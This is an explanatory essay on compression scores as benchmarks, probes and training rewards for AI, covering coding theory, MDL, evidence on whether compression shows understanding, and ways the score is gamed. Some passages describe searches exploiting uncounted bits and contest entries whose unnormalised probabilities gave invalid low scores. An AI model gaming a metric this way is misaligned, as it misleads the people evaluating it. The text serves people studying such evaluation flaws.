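# Compression as a measure or reward of AI understanding, and how it can be gamed

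## Codes, code lengths and compression scores

Data compression means rewriting data in fewer bits (0s and 1s) so that a program can later restore the original. Programs such as zip do this by exploiting regularities. If a file repeats one phrase a thousand times, the compressed version can store the phrase once, with a count. Because data without regularities do not shrink, AI researchers have proposed scoring AI systems by how few bits they need to describe a text, a set of labels or a stream of experience. This number of bits is called a code length, and lower is better. Some researchers also train systems to reduce it. A code length is meaningful only if someone could rebuild the data from the bits counted, and there are several ways to report a low number even when the data could not be rebuilt from them.

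### Codes that a receiver can read

A code assigns each item a sender might send its own string of bits, called a codeword. The code is lossless if a receiver can always recover the exact item from its codeword. JPEG compression is usually not lossless, because it drops detail that the eye is likely to miss. Distinct codewords are not enough when a message contains many symbols in a row, as most messages do. For example, if the symbols a, b, c and d have the codewords 0, 1, 01 and 10, a receiver who gets 01 cannot tell whether the sender meant c or ab. A comma between codewords would remove the ambiguity, but the channel carries only 0s and 1s.

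A prefix code solves this by allowing no codeword to begin another. Take a = 0, b = 10, c = 110 and d = 111. The message abacabad becomes 01001100100111, which the receiver reads from the left. The first bit, 0, is a complete codeword, so the first symbol is a. The next bit, 1, is not a complete codeword but 10 is, so the second symbol is b. The receiver decodes the rest in the same way. Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any code whose messages can be decoded in only one way can be replaced by a prefix code that produces messages of the same lengths, so we can consider only prefix codes without losing any compression.

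A code can have only a few short codewords, because each one limits what the others can be. If the symbol a has the codeword 0, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all possible bit strings. A codeword of length 2 rules out a quarter of them, and a codeword of length L rules out a fraction 2^(-L). These fractions cannot add up to more than the whole, which gives the Kraft inequality: the sum of 2^(-L) over all codewords of a decodable code is at most 1. For the code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no codeword could get shorter unless another got longer. For the ambiguous code, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, which is enough to prove that no receiver could read it reliably. Conversely, a prefix code exists for any list of lengths that keeps the sum at or below 1.

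The message abacabad takes 14 bits in this code, against 16 if every symbol had a two-bit codeword (00, 01, 10, 11). The code saves bits here because a is common. In a text where the four symbols are equally frequent, it averages 2.25 bits per symbol, which is worse than the 2 bits of the plain code. Every code favours some messages at the expense of others, and it can favour only a few by much. Grünwald's counting argument shows that, whatever the code, fewer than one in a million bit strings of a given length can shrink by more than 20 bits. The argument requires the code to be fixed before anyone sees the data, because someone who has seen a file can write a code that gives that file the codeword 1.

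### From probabilities to bits

Each term 2^(-L) in the Kraft sum can be read as the probability of a codeword of length L. Conversely, a probability p corresponds to a length of -log2 p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each further halving adds a bit. If a distribution is normalised, meaning that its probabilities over all possible outcomes sum to 1, these lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, so a prefix code exists with the lengths rounded up to whole bits. If the symbols occur with those probabilities, no prefix code gives a shorter message on average than the unrounded lengths would.

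Rounding code lengths up to whole bits matters when a model is nearly certain. A symbol with probability 0.99 should take 0.0145 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Huffman coding, the standard way to build the best code with whole-bit codewords, can therefore waste up to one bit per symbol. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the entire message as a single codeword.

*Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) uses the message "eaii!" as an example. Its model gives six symbols fixed probabilities, and each symbol gets a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. Of the four symbols in the message, a has the stretch from 0 to 0.2, e from 0.2 to 0.5, i from 0.5 to 0.6, and the exclamation mark, which signals the end of the message, from 0.9 to 1. The encoder starts with the whole line. The first symbol, e, narrows it to the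 interval from 0.2 to 0.5. The next, a, keeps the first fifth of that, from 0.2 to 0.26. The first i narrows the interval to 0.23–0.236, the second to 0.233–0.2336, and the exclamation mark to 0.23354–0.2336. Any number inside the last interval identifies the message. Given 0.23355, for example, the decoder finds that the number lies in the stretch for e, outputs e, narrows its own interval in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the exclamation mark.

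The width of the final interval is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00006, which is the probability of the whole message under the model. The ideal length is -log2 0.00006, or 14.02 bits, and 15 binary digits are enough to pick out a stretch inside the interval. In general the overhead stays below two bits. MacKay (2002) explains why in a draft textbook on information theory. A string of binary digits also marks out a stretch of the line, and the message's interval always contains such a stretch at least a quarter as wide, which takes at most two more bits to specify. This overhead applies once to the whole text, however long it is, while a symbol-by-symbol code may lose an average of one bit per symbol.

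The probabilities may change at each step, so the model can be anything from a fixed table to a large neural network that rereads all the preceding text. Witten and colleagues state that the decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities as the encoder in the same context. If the probabilities differ, the decoder narrows to the wrong interval and everything after that point may be decoded incorrectly.

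### Log-loss and bits per byte

The log-loss of an outcome is -log2 p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it, so the log-loss of the text is the sum of the log-losses of its symbols. This sum gives the length of the compressed file to within two bits, so most researchers don't produce the file. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, mainly report the log-loss, since the arithmetic coder would add less than two bits to each item. The shortcut is sound when the arithmetic coder could have run, but one can also calculate a log-loss in cases where no decoder would work.

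Language models add two complications of unit. They predict tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word or part of a word, and their training software usually reports the loss with natural logarithms, in units called nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. To compare models that cut text into different tokens, researchers convert the loss to bits per byte, the total code length divided by the number of bytes in the original text:

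bits per byte = (loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

Suppose a model's tokeniser cuts a text of one million bytes into 250,000 tokens, and the model's average loss is 2.80 nats per token. That is 4.04 bits per token or, at a quarter of a token per byte, 1.01 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so the compressed file would be about 126,000 bytes. A second model with a smaller vocabulary cuts the same text into 400,000 tokens and has a loss of 1.75 nats per token. Its loss per token is much lower, but it has more tokens to encode, so its score is also 1.01 bits per byte. A mistake in counting either tokens or bytes would change the score without any change in the model.

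### Sending the model as well

So far the receiver has had the model from the start. If the model was itself fitted to the data, that is too generous, because part of the information about the data has travelled inside the model. The description length of data is the code length of the data together with whatever model is needed to read them. There are two common ways of counting it, and ten binary digits are enough to show both:

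1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1

Sent as they stand, they cost 10 bits. Eight of the ten are 1s, which suggests a biased coin.

A two-part code sends a model first and then the data encoded with that model. In a set-up borrowed from Grünwald, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on nine coins, whose probabilities of a 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The sender looks at the data and picks the coin with probability 0.8. Under this coin each 1 takes 0.32 bits and each 0 takes 2.32 bits, so the ten digits, eight of them 1s, take 7.22 bits. The receiver also needs to know which coin was used to decode them, and naming one coin out of nine takes log2 9, or 3.17 bits. The total is 10.39 bits, slightly more than sending the digits raw, because using the coin on only ten digits saves fewer bits than naming it takes. If the pattern continued for 100 digits with 80 ones, the data would take 72.2 bits and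 naming the coin would still take 3.17, for a total of 75.4 bits, well under the 100 needed to send the digits raw.

The length of the first part depends on how precisely the sender describes the model. Choosing among 999 coins, spaced a thousandth apart, would take almost 10 bits. A probability with unlimited decimals would take infinitely many, so a two-part code has to state a finite precision for its parameters, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out. Grünwald shows that for well-behaved models, a sensible precision needs about half of log2 n bits per parameter for n data points. For one parameter and 100 digits, that is 3.3 bits, close to the number needed to choose among the nine coins. For more complicated models, there is no natural choice of scheme, and the same model can have a short description in one scheme and a very long one in another. *From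 Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives this as the main problem with simple two-part codes.

A prequential code encodes each item with a model trained only on the items already sent. The receiver has those items too and can train the same model, so the sender never sends it. For the ten digits, a suitable rule is Laplace's, which estimates the probability that the next digit is a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two.

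| Digit to send | Estimate made from earlier digits | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 2/9 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 7/10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 8/11 | 0.46 |

The middle column gives the estimated probability of the digit that came next. The code lengths add up to 8.95 bits, less than for the raw digits or the two-part code. For 100 digits with 80 ones, the prequential total would be 75.5 bits, almost the same as the two-part code's 75.4. Laplace's added ones prevent any digit from getting a probability of zero. A rule that used the bare frequencies would, after two 1s and no 0s, give a 0 a probability of zero, and its code length would be infinite.

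With hindsight, the best coin encodes the digits in 7.22 bits. The prequential total is 1.73 bits longer because that coin was not known at the start, and this difference is called the regret. Researchers can measure the regret for neural networks without describing their weights, whereas a two-part code would have to describe millions of weights or more at some chosen precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as an exchange between Alice, who has, for example, a set of images with their labels, and Bob, who has only the images. They first agree on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels, encoded with the untrained network. Both then train the network on that block, Alice uses the trained network to encode the next block, and they repeat this until Bob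 has all the labels. By training on them, Bob obtains the same final network as Alice without her sending any weights. Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its trained weights.

The total excludes whatever Bob had at the start. The images in particular are side information, meaning anything the receiver has that is not counted in the message. Leaving them out is fair when measuring how well a network learns labels from images, but it would be absurd to present the result as the number of bits needed to describe the images.

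### The shortest program

Coin models and neural networks can express only some regularities. The most general way to describe data is to write a program that prints it. The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, an idea that Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. The value depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, so the choice matters little for long data.

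Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly about as long as the sequence, because the program has to contain the digits themselves. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order. A code based on a biased coin like the one above shortens it to roughly 7,200 bits, and if it has no other pattern, no program will be much shorter. The digits of π look as patternless as the fair coin's, but a short program can print any number of them. A statistical test that only counts digits would not detect this regularity.

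No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every sequence. If one could, a short program could use it to search all sequences in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that sequence's complexity would then be at most the length of the short program, which is far less than a million bits, a contradiction. In practice, the length of a program that prints the data is therefore only an upper bound on their complexity, since a shorter program may exist.

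The minimum description length principle is the practical substitute. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed behind them, and proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. The two-part form selects the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. For points scattered around a curve, a straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode, while a curve through every point leaves no errors but takes many bits to describe. The shortest total description usually comes from a curve between these extremes. Rissanen's first papers used only two-part codes, and he introduced prequential codes in 1984.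 Grünwald stresses that the principle is a strategy for learning from limited data, not an assumption that the world is simple, and that it will select more complicated models as data accumulate.

### Three uses of the score

Researchers put code lengths to three different uses, and an error in the counting does different damage in each.

A compression score used as a benchmark ranks systems by how few bits they need to encode the same data. The data may be text, scored in bits per byte, or, as in Qin and Zhang's experiments, chess moves and protein sequences that a language model encodes with the help of tools. If one entrant leaves something out of its bit count, the ranking is wrong, but the systems are unaffected.

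Other researchers use code length to measure a representation, the internal numbers that a neural network computes from its input. They train a probe, a small model that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from those numbers. They then count the bits needed to send the correct labels to a receiver who already has the representation. A short code suggests that the representation makes the property easy to learn. The representation is side information by design, so the count covers only the labels and the probe. If the count left out the probe, the probe could compute the property itself, and the short code would be wrongly attributed to the representation.

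The score can also serve in training, as an objective to minimise or as a reward. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) evolved small networks to predict strings from artificial languages, including one whose strings are a run of a's followed by equally many b's. They started from a network that already solved the task perfectly and searched for improvements with a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best. When the algorithm minimised only the code length of the training data, subject to a ceiling on network size, the data took 1,488 bits and the network 430, a total of 1,918. When it minimised the sum of both parts, the data took 1,529 bits and the network 139, a total of 1,668. On a test set of all strings up to a set length, the smaller network came within 0.1% of the best possible score. The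 larger network was 13% worse than the best possible, and its code length would have been infinite if Abudy and colleagues had not replaced its zero probabilities with tiny positive ones.

The experiment also shows why a counting error is most serious in training. Nobody designed the larger network to exploit the missing 430 bits. The search found them because the score didn't count them, and a stronger search will find smaller omissions. Whether a compression score is used as a training reward, a ranking or a probe, interpreting it requires first establishing whether a receiver could rebuild the data from what was counted.

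## Whether better compression shows understanding

If a code's length counts every bit a receiver would need to rebuild the data, a short code shows that the system predicts the data well. Many researchers also conclude that the system understands the data, or the part of the world the data describe. They argue that prediction and compression are interchangeable, that predicting rich data well requires a model of whatever produced the data, and that such a model either is understanding or is good evidence of it.

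### The argument step by step

An arithmetic coder turns any predictor into a compressor. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor, and Delétang and colleagues have used an ordinary file compressor this way to generate data. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, uses the digits of π as an example in the prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. Only someone who recognises the digits can compress them or predict the next one.

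Text is rich data for this argument because people write about everything they know. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that completing "Roses are" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?". Hutter's page illustrates this with an encyclopedia paragraph about markup languages with twelve words missing. A reader can guess that the two gaps before "documents" are HTML and XML by matching strings elsewhere in the paragraph. Filling another gap with "represented" takes some knowledge of English grammar, and only someone who knows markup languages is likely to think of "attribute values". A compressor with the same knowledge could encode each of these words in very few bits.

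Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to language models, which learn by predicting the next token. In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he used compression to explain why models can learn from data without labels (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*). *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes him saying more bluntly in a 2023 interview that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality." His example is a detective story that names the criminal near the end. To predict the name reliably, a model would have to work out from the clues who did it.

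The last step, from a good model to understanding, has a strong and a weak form. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin stated the strong form as "comprehension is compression". Mahoney's weaker version concerns only behaviour. He argued that compressing text optimally is harder than winning Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the judge knows this. Human answers then surprise the judge by 0.88 bits on average. A machine that always says "yes" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so the judge would find it at least as convincing as a person. The best compressor, however, has to match the human probabilities exactly. This machine would fail as a compressor because it gives "no" a probability of zero and so could not encode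 it.

Mahoney's proof concerns an optimal compressor, which nobody has. The proof does not establish that an imperfect compressor understands more than another if its files are 5% smaller, so that claim needs separate evidence.

### Evidence from compressors and language models

In the same paper, Mahoney tested seven compression programs of the 1990s on *Alice in Wonderland* and a Thomas Hardy novel, both reduced to 26 letters and the space. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice* and 1.94 for the Hardy novel. Experiments in which people predicted the next character had shown that such text contains at most 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney then swapped letters within words, whole words, or whole phrases, which disrupted spelling, grammar and meaning respectively. The swaps were reversible and left the file's size and information content unchanged. The programs that had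 compressed the original text best lost more of their compression when the swaps disrupted grammar and meaning, because they made the most use of both.

Compressors have since gone well below 1.3 bits per character. The record on Hutter's page is about 116 million bytes for a billion-byte file, or 0.93 bits per character. The comparison with people is loose because about a quarter of that file is tables, links and other markup, and Claude Shannon's original estimates for people ranged from 0.6 to 1.3.

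In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on 31 language models, including Meta's Llama 1 and 2 and Alibaba's first Qwen models, all now long superseded. They used average scores on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics as a stand-in for intelligence. For each area, they measured compression on roughly 100 million characters of matching text: web pages, code from GitHub (mostly Python) and mathematics papers. They used the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. All the models were base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, and they gave each the same context of 1,900 tokens.

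The correlation between average benchmark score and bits per character was -0.93 overall and about -0.95 within each area, where -1 would put every point exactly on a falling line. The models' average scores were typically about three percentage points off the line. The fit was much weaker when the text did not match the task, such as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. These models scored higher than expected from their compression, and they gave benchmark questions such high probabilities that some of the questions had probably been in their training data. This risk of memorised benchmarks counts in favour of compression as a measure, since fresh text is easy to collect and the models had no chance to memorise it.

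The linear relation between compression and benchmark scores is weaker evidence about understanding. Larger models with more training tend to do better on both, so the two would correlate across models even if little besides this common cause connected them. Whether high benchmark scores show understanding is also disputed. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports that later studies found the same linear relation for more model families and benchmarks, but objects that researchers had treated code as a kind of natural language. Code has strict syntax and expresses abstractions through explicit constructs such as functions and classes, so a relation found in prose may not hold in the same form for code.

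### Short descriptions that nobody can find

Prediction and compression are provably interchangeable when both use the same probabilities, but the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can find good probabilities. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives the example of a file of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". The file has a very short description, consisting of its original contents, the key and the encryption method. Without the key, the file looks random, and compressing it would require guessing the key or breaking the encryption. A failure to compress data may therefore be due to a lack of computing power or secret information, rather than a lack of structure in the data.

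People are an awkward case for the argument because they understand text but cannot compress it efficiently. Mahoney replies that people do the hard part, which is judging that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". Decompression also requires reproducing the compressor's probabilities exactly, which is easy for computers but not for people, whose judgements vary from person to person and from day to day. The reply is convincing, but it also means that we have no direct measurement of how well a person who understands a text would compress it.

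### Kepler and the stenographer

A harder objection to the claim that good prediction requires a model of the source is that data can be compressed without understanding what it describes. In the decades around 1600, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more precisely than anyone before him, and Johannes Kepler derived three laws from his records. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and those further from the Sun take longer to complete an orbit. With these laws and a few numbers for each planet, one can calculate its positions instead of storing them. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, which also makes it much shorter but requires no knowledge of planets.

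Code length can wrongly rank the stenographer's shorthand above Kepler's laws, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 entries, each with 40 bits of words and labels and 30 bits of position, for a total of 700,000 bits. Shorthand cuts the words to 5 bits per entry, which brings the total to 350,000. Kepler's laws leave the words alone and cut the positions to 10 bits per entry, enough to record the small errors of observation, which brings the total to 500,000, or 150,000 more than with shorthand. These totals leave out the abbreviations and the laws themselves, which would add comparatively little.

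A defender can answer that neither of them has the best code, since using both the shorthand and the laws would take only 150,000 bits. Once every competitor has found the shorthand, they can get ahead only by learning some astronomy. On this view, a compression score is weak evidence of understanding when compressors are crude and stronger evidence as they approach the limit, because the easy savings run out first. Mahoney's experiment with the swapped words fits this, since the better programs relied more on grammar and meaning. But nobody knows where the limit is for real text, so the score alone can't show how much of the easy saving remains.

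Queloz and Beckmann do not conclude that the stenographer understood nothing, since the shorthand exploits real patterns, though only in Brahe's notation. They call compression "promiscuous", meaning that the same data can be shortened by exploiting very different structures. A language model might therefore have picked up regularities among words, the grammar of the language, or the structure of the things the words describe. A score on one body of text cannot distinguish these, but testing on different data sometimes can. For example, the shorthand would not shorten a catalogue written in another notation, but Kepler's laws would still predict where Venus will be.

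The writer of Sutskever's detective story may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues, without deducing anything. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses this example to argue that a predictor may need abilities that the process behind the data lacks. In one of its experiments, a program drew up a random table of how often each of eight symbols follows each of the others, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. A language model saw the sequence and only part of the table. Its final loss matched the best that a predictor could reach by using the visible part and estimating the hidden part from the symbols so far. The program that generated the sequence did no estimating. This supports Sutskever in a small, artificial case, since the training objective alone was enough to make the model infer hidden causes.

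Another experiment in the paper used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule numbered 54, moving patterns emerge that collide in regular ways. When transformers with limited computing power had to predict a row many steps ahead, they did best if they predicted it directly, probably because they learned how these patterns behave. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. It had most likely learned the simple rule that generated the data. So a good predictor must capture some regularity in the data, but which one depends on how much it can compute, and it may not be the rule that generated the data.

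### Structure and noise in a code length

A total code length also includes both the regularities in the data and the details that follow no pattern. The previous section's patternless sequence of 10,000 binary digits, four-fifths of them 0s, has a code length of about 7,200 bits. Only 13 or 14 of those bits are needed to state that it has 2,000 ones, which is all there is to learn about the sequence. Nearly all the rest distinguish it from the other sequences with the same number of ones.

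Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, makes the distinction precise. The sophistication of a sequence is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set that has the sequence as a typical member. A member is typical if, given the set, there is no much shorter way to specify it than to give its position in a list of all the members. Sophistication is low for a repeating sequence. It is also low for coin tosses, because "all sequences of 10,000 digits" is a simple set.

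Sophistication allows unlimited computing time, which makes it a poor guide to what real systems can learn. Encrypted zeros count as simple, although they look random to everyone without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore adds a time limit T. Among all programs P that assign normalised probabilities to data X within the limit, it takes the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

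where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. This is the two-part code again, restricted to programs that are fast enough. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, a measure of the structure an observer with that much computing time can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to such an observer.

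The amounts of learnable structure and noise differed across three cellular automata. Language models were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, they soon predicted the result almost perfectly, so there was little structure to learn and little noise left. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and nearly everything counted as noise. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly, and they absorbed a large amount of structure. The programs for the three rules are about equally short. Judged by total code length, the rule 30 data would seem to contain the most information, even though the models learned nothing from them.

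One can roughly estimate the epiplexity of real data by measuring the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss, which is the regret of the prequential code measured against the finished model. A stricter method, in which a second model learns from text generated by the first, usually gives a figure several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly. By the stricter method, text contained more structure than chess games, and chess games contained more than small images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was noise, such as the exact values of pixels.

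Ben Rudiak-Gould raised this problem in an online newsgroup soon after Hutter launched the prize (Rudiak-Gould and Bowery, 2006). He objected that a lossless record of physics experiments might consist of a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of randomness, so intelligence would hardly help a compressor. According to the Hutter Prize page, however, noise cannot change the contestants' order because they all face the same noise, and nobody can be sure in advance what is noise. For example, typing errors that swap y and z look random, but they are probably more common among writers from countries with a certain keyboard layout, and a compressor that used this pattern would save bits.

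Noise in a file doesn't change how systems rank on it, but it makes the percentage differences between their scores smaller. Suppose a file contains 990,000 bits of noise, and two systems encode everything else in 10,000 and 5,000 bits. Their totals are 1,000,000 and 995,000. The second system needs half as many bits for the part that depends on finding structure, but its total is only 0.5% smaller. Scores on different datasets are even harder to compare, because a longer code may mean that the data contains more noise or more to learn.

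A chess experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that a model can learn more from data that are harder to compress. Some transformers were trained on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order is harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the pieces got where they are, and it gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is a reason not to judge what a model has learned by its final loss. But because the two groups encoded differently arranged data, the experiment doesn't show that the worse of two compressors of the same file understands it better.

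### Whether models favour the shorter rule

If training a model amounts to compression, the model might favor simple explanations, and favor truth over error where the truth is simpler. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this on small transformers trained on contradictory mathematics. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give each solution half the probability.

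One experiment, the description-length ladder, lengthened the false rule's description in steps. The false rule for multiplication added to the correct result, a × b, a number from a fixed table of L entries, chosen by the remainder when a is divided by L. With L = 1, the rule always added the same number. With L = 64, its description had to include 64 numbers. The size of the errors and the number of corrupted steps stayed the same, and the solutions hardly differed in length. If models prefer rules with short descriptions, they should favor the correct answer more as L increases.

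At first sight, models with 86 million parameters improved. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of the false solution in the training text, and the correct solution's share of the two rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. The bottom row of the table gives a fuller count, which includes every false solution that the rule could have produced for the problem using any entry in the rule's own table.

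| Share of probability on the correct solution | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 16 | L = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the one false solution in the training text | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Against all false solutions the rule could produce | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The rise disappears under the fuller count. A model that hasn't learned the table can't predict which number to add, so it spreads its probability for a false answer over several candidates. Suppose it gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten false ones. The correct solution then has a share of 50/55, or 91%, against any single false one, even though the model has no overall preference for correct answers. To check the fuller count, Krestnikov trained models of the same size on text without any false rule. They put 99.7% of the probability on the correct solution, so the count would have shown a strong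 preference in models of this size if there had been one. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim in the paper's first version that the preference for correct answers grows with the length of the false rule.

This refutes only one hopeful extension of the argument from compression. The training text contained both solutions equally often, so the best possible code gives each a probability of one half, regardless of which is correct. A model that assigns these probabilities has correctly modelled the source of the text, including its errors. The ladder is also a less direct test of simplicity than it seems. The models learned less and less of the table as it grew, so the ladder didn't compare a short rule with a long one after the models had mastered both.

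Other experiments in the paper suggest that the correct solution's share depends on whether a model can predict the errors. At 86 million parameters, that share under the fuller count was 59.0% against random errors but 48.8%, no better than chance, against a single false rule applied consistently. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible false solutions the same and changed only how the training text picked one. The correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% when the choice was random, and between 43% and 45% when it was determined by a visible digit in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. Krestnikov notes that predictable errors also take less space to store, so compression may still explain the difference, but the experiment did not measure it.

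Grokking provides better evidence for a link between short descriptions and learning. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to solve new ones. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured the complexity of such networks by compressing them. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation, which favours simpler solutions, stayed complex and never generalised. The training data in these experiments followed one consistent rule, whereas Krestnikov's models had to account for two rival sources. Neither experiment shows that a model which has found a compact rule has found a true one.

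### From a good model to understanding

If a system does compress a text by modelling the things it describes, Queloz and Beckmann would say that it understands those things to some degree. They define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a domain relate, one that makes it possible to predict and compress data from that domain. On this view, compression is a consequence of understanding, its "representational shadow", and Chaitin's slogan is wrong if it means that the two are identical. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld had defended the claim that they are identical in a 2018 work.

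One objection is that a zip program compresses text but understands nothing. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does track which strings recur and which symbols are common, but that these are patterns in the file, not in what the text describes. Their definition lets understanding vary by degree and domain, so the program's grasp of repeated strings is not a counterexample. Readers who think understanding requires more than a predictive model, such as conscious experience, will not accept the definition, and no compression score could settle that disagreement.

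Extreme brevity can also make things harder to understand. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives with a single one, "not both", written ↑. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements quickly become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann reply that, by the ordinary standard of description length, this saves nothing, because the smaller vocabulary makes everything expressed in it longer. How much a short description helps also depends on its purpose, since someone studying logic itself learns something important from the fact that one connective is enough.

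Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people associate understanding with short, general principles, even though some excellent predictors have none. People need to judge quickly whom to trust and learn from, and they can do so by checking whether someone can state the principle behind a result. A system trained only to predict doesn't need to state principles, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, in which it predicts accurately using a model too complicated for anyone to explain. They place many current neural networks in this category.

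If they are right, a good compression score is evidence of one sign of understanding among several. Others are explaining a principle, solving unusually hard problems, saying what would happen if conditions were different, and making systematic rather than erratic errors. A text corpus tests these only as far as its writers happened to write about them. The Hutter Prize page defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names two ingredients, compression and the pursuit of goals. A compressor that only predicts text pursues no goals, so even on Hutter's account its score measures just one of the two.

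## Scores from probabilities that do not sum to one

A useless model can get a low score if its probabilities sum to more than 1. Suppose a program has to predict the suit of a card drawn from a full, shuffled pack, and gives each of the four suits a probability of 0.9. Whichever suit comes up, the log-loss is -log2 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. No decodable code has codewords that short for all four suits, because their Kraft sum would be 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and the limit is 1. Dividing each probability by 3.6 makes them sum to 1. Each suit then has a probability of 0.25 and a log-loss of 2 bits, which is the correct score for a program with no information about the card.

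Over 1,000 such draws, the invalid score would be 152 bits, while a readable message needs 2,000. A sender can distinguish at most 2^152 of the 2^2000 possible sequences of suits with 152 bits. In general, if the probabilities at a step sum to Z, the log-loss for that step understates the length of the properly normalised code by log2 Z bits, which is 1.85 bits here. A sum below 1 doesn't cause this problem, because the code is readable but longer than necessary.

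In the spring of 2026, many participants in a public compression contest submitted entries with the same fault as the card program, though it was harder to see.

### The Parameter Golf contest

From 18 March to 30 April 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train a small language model to predict web text. Entrants could train for up to ten minutes on eight H100 processors, and their weights and training code together could take up at most 16 MB. The score was bits per byte on a fixed part of FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text. A script calculated the log-loss without requiring a compressed file, and entrants could change the calculation.

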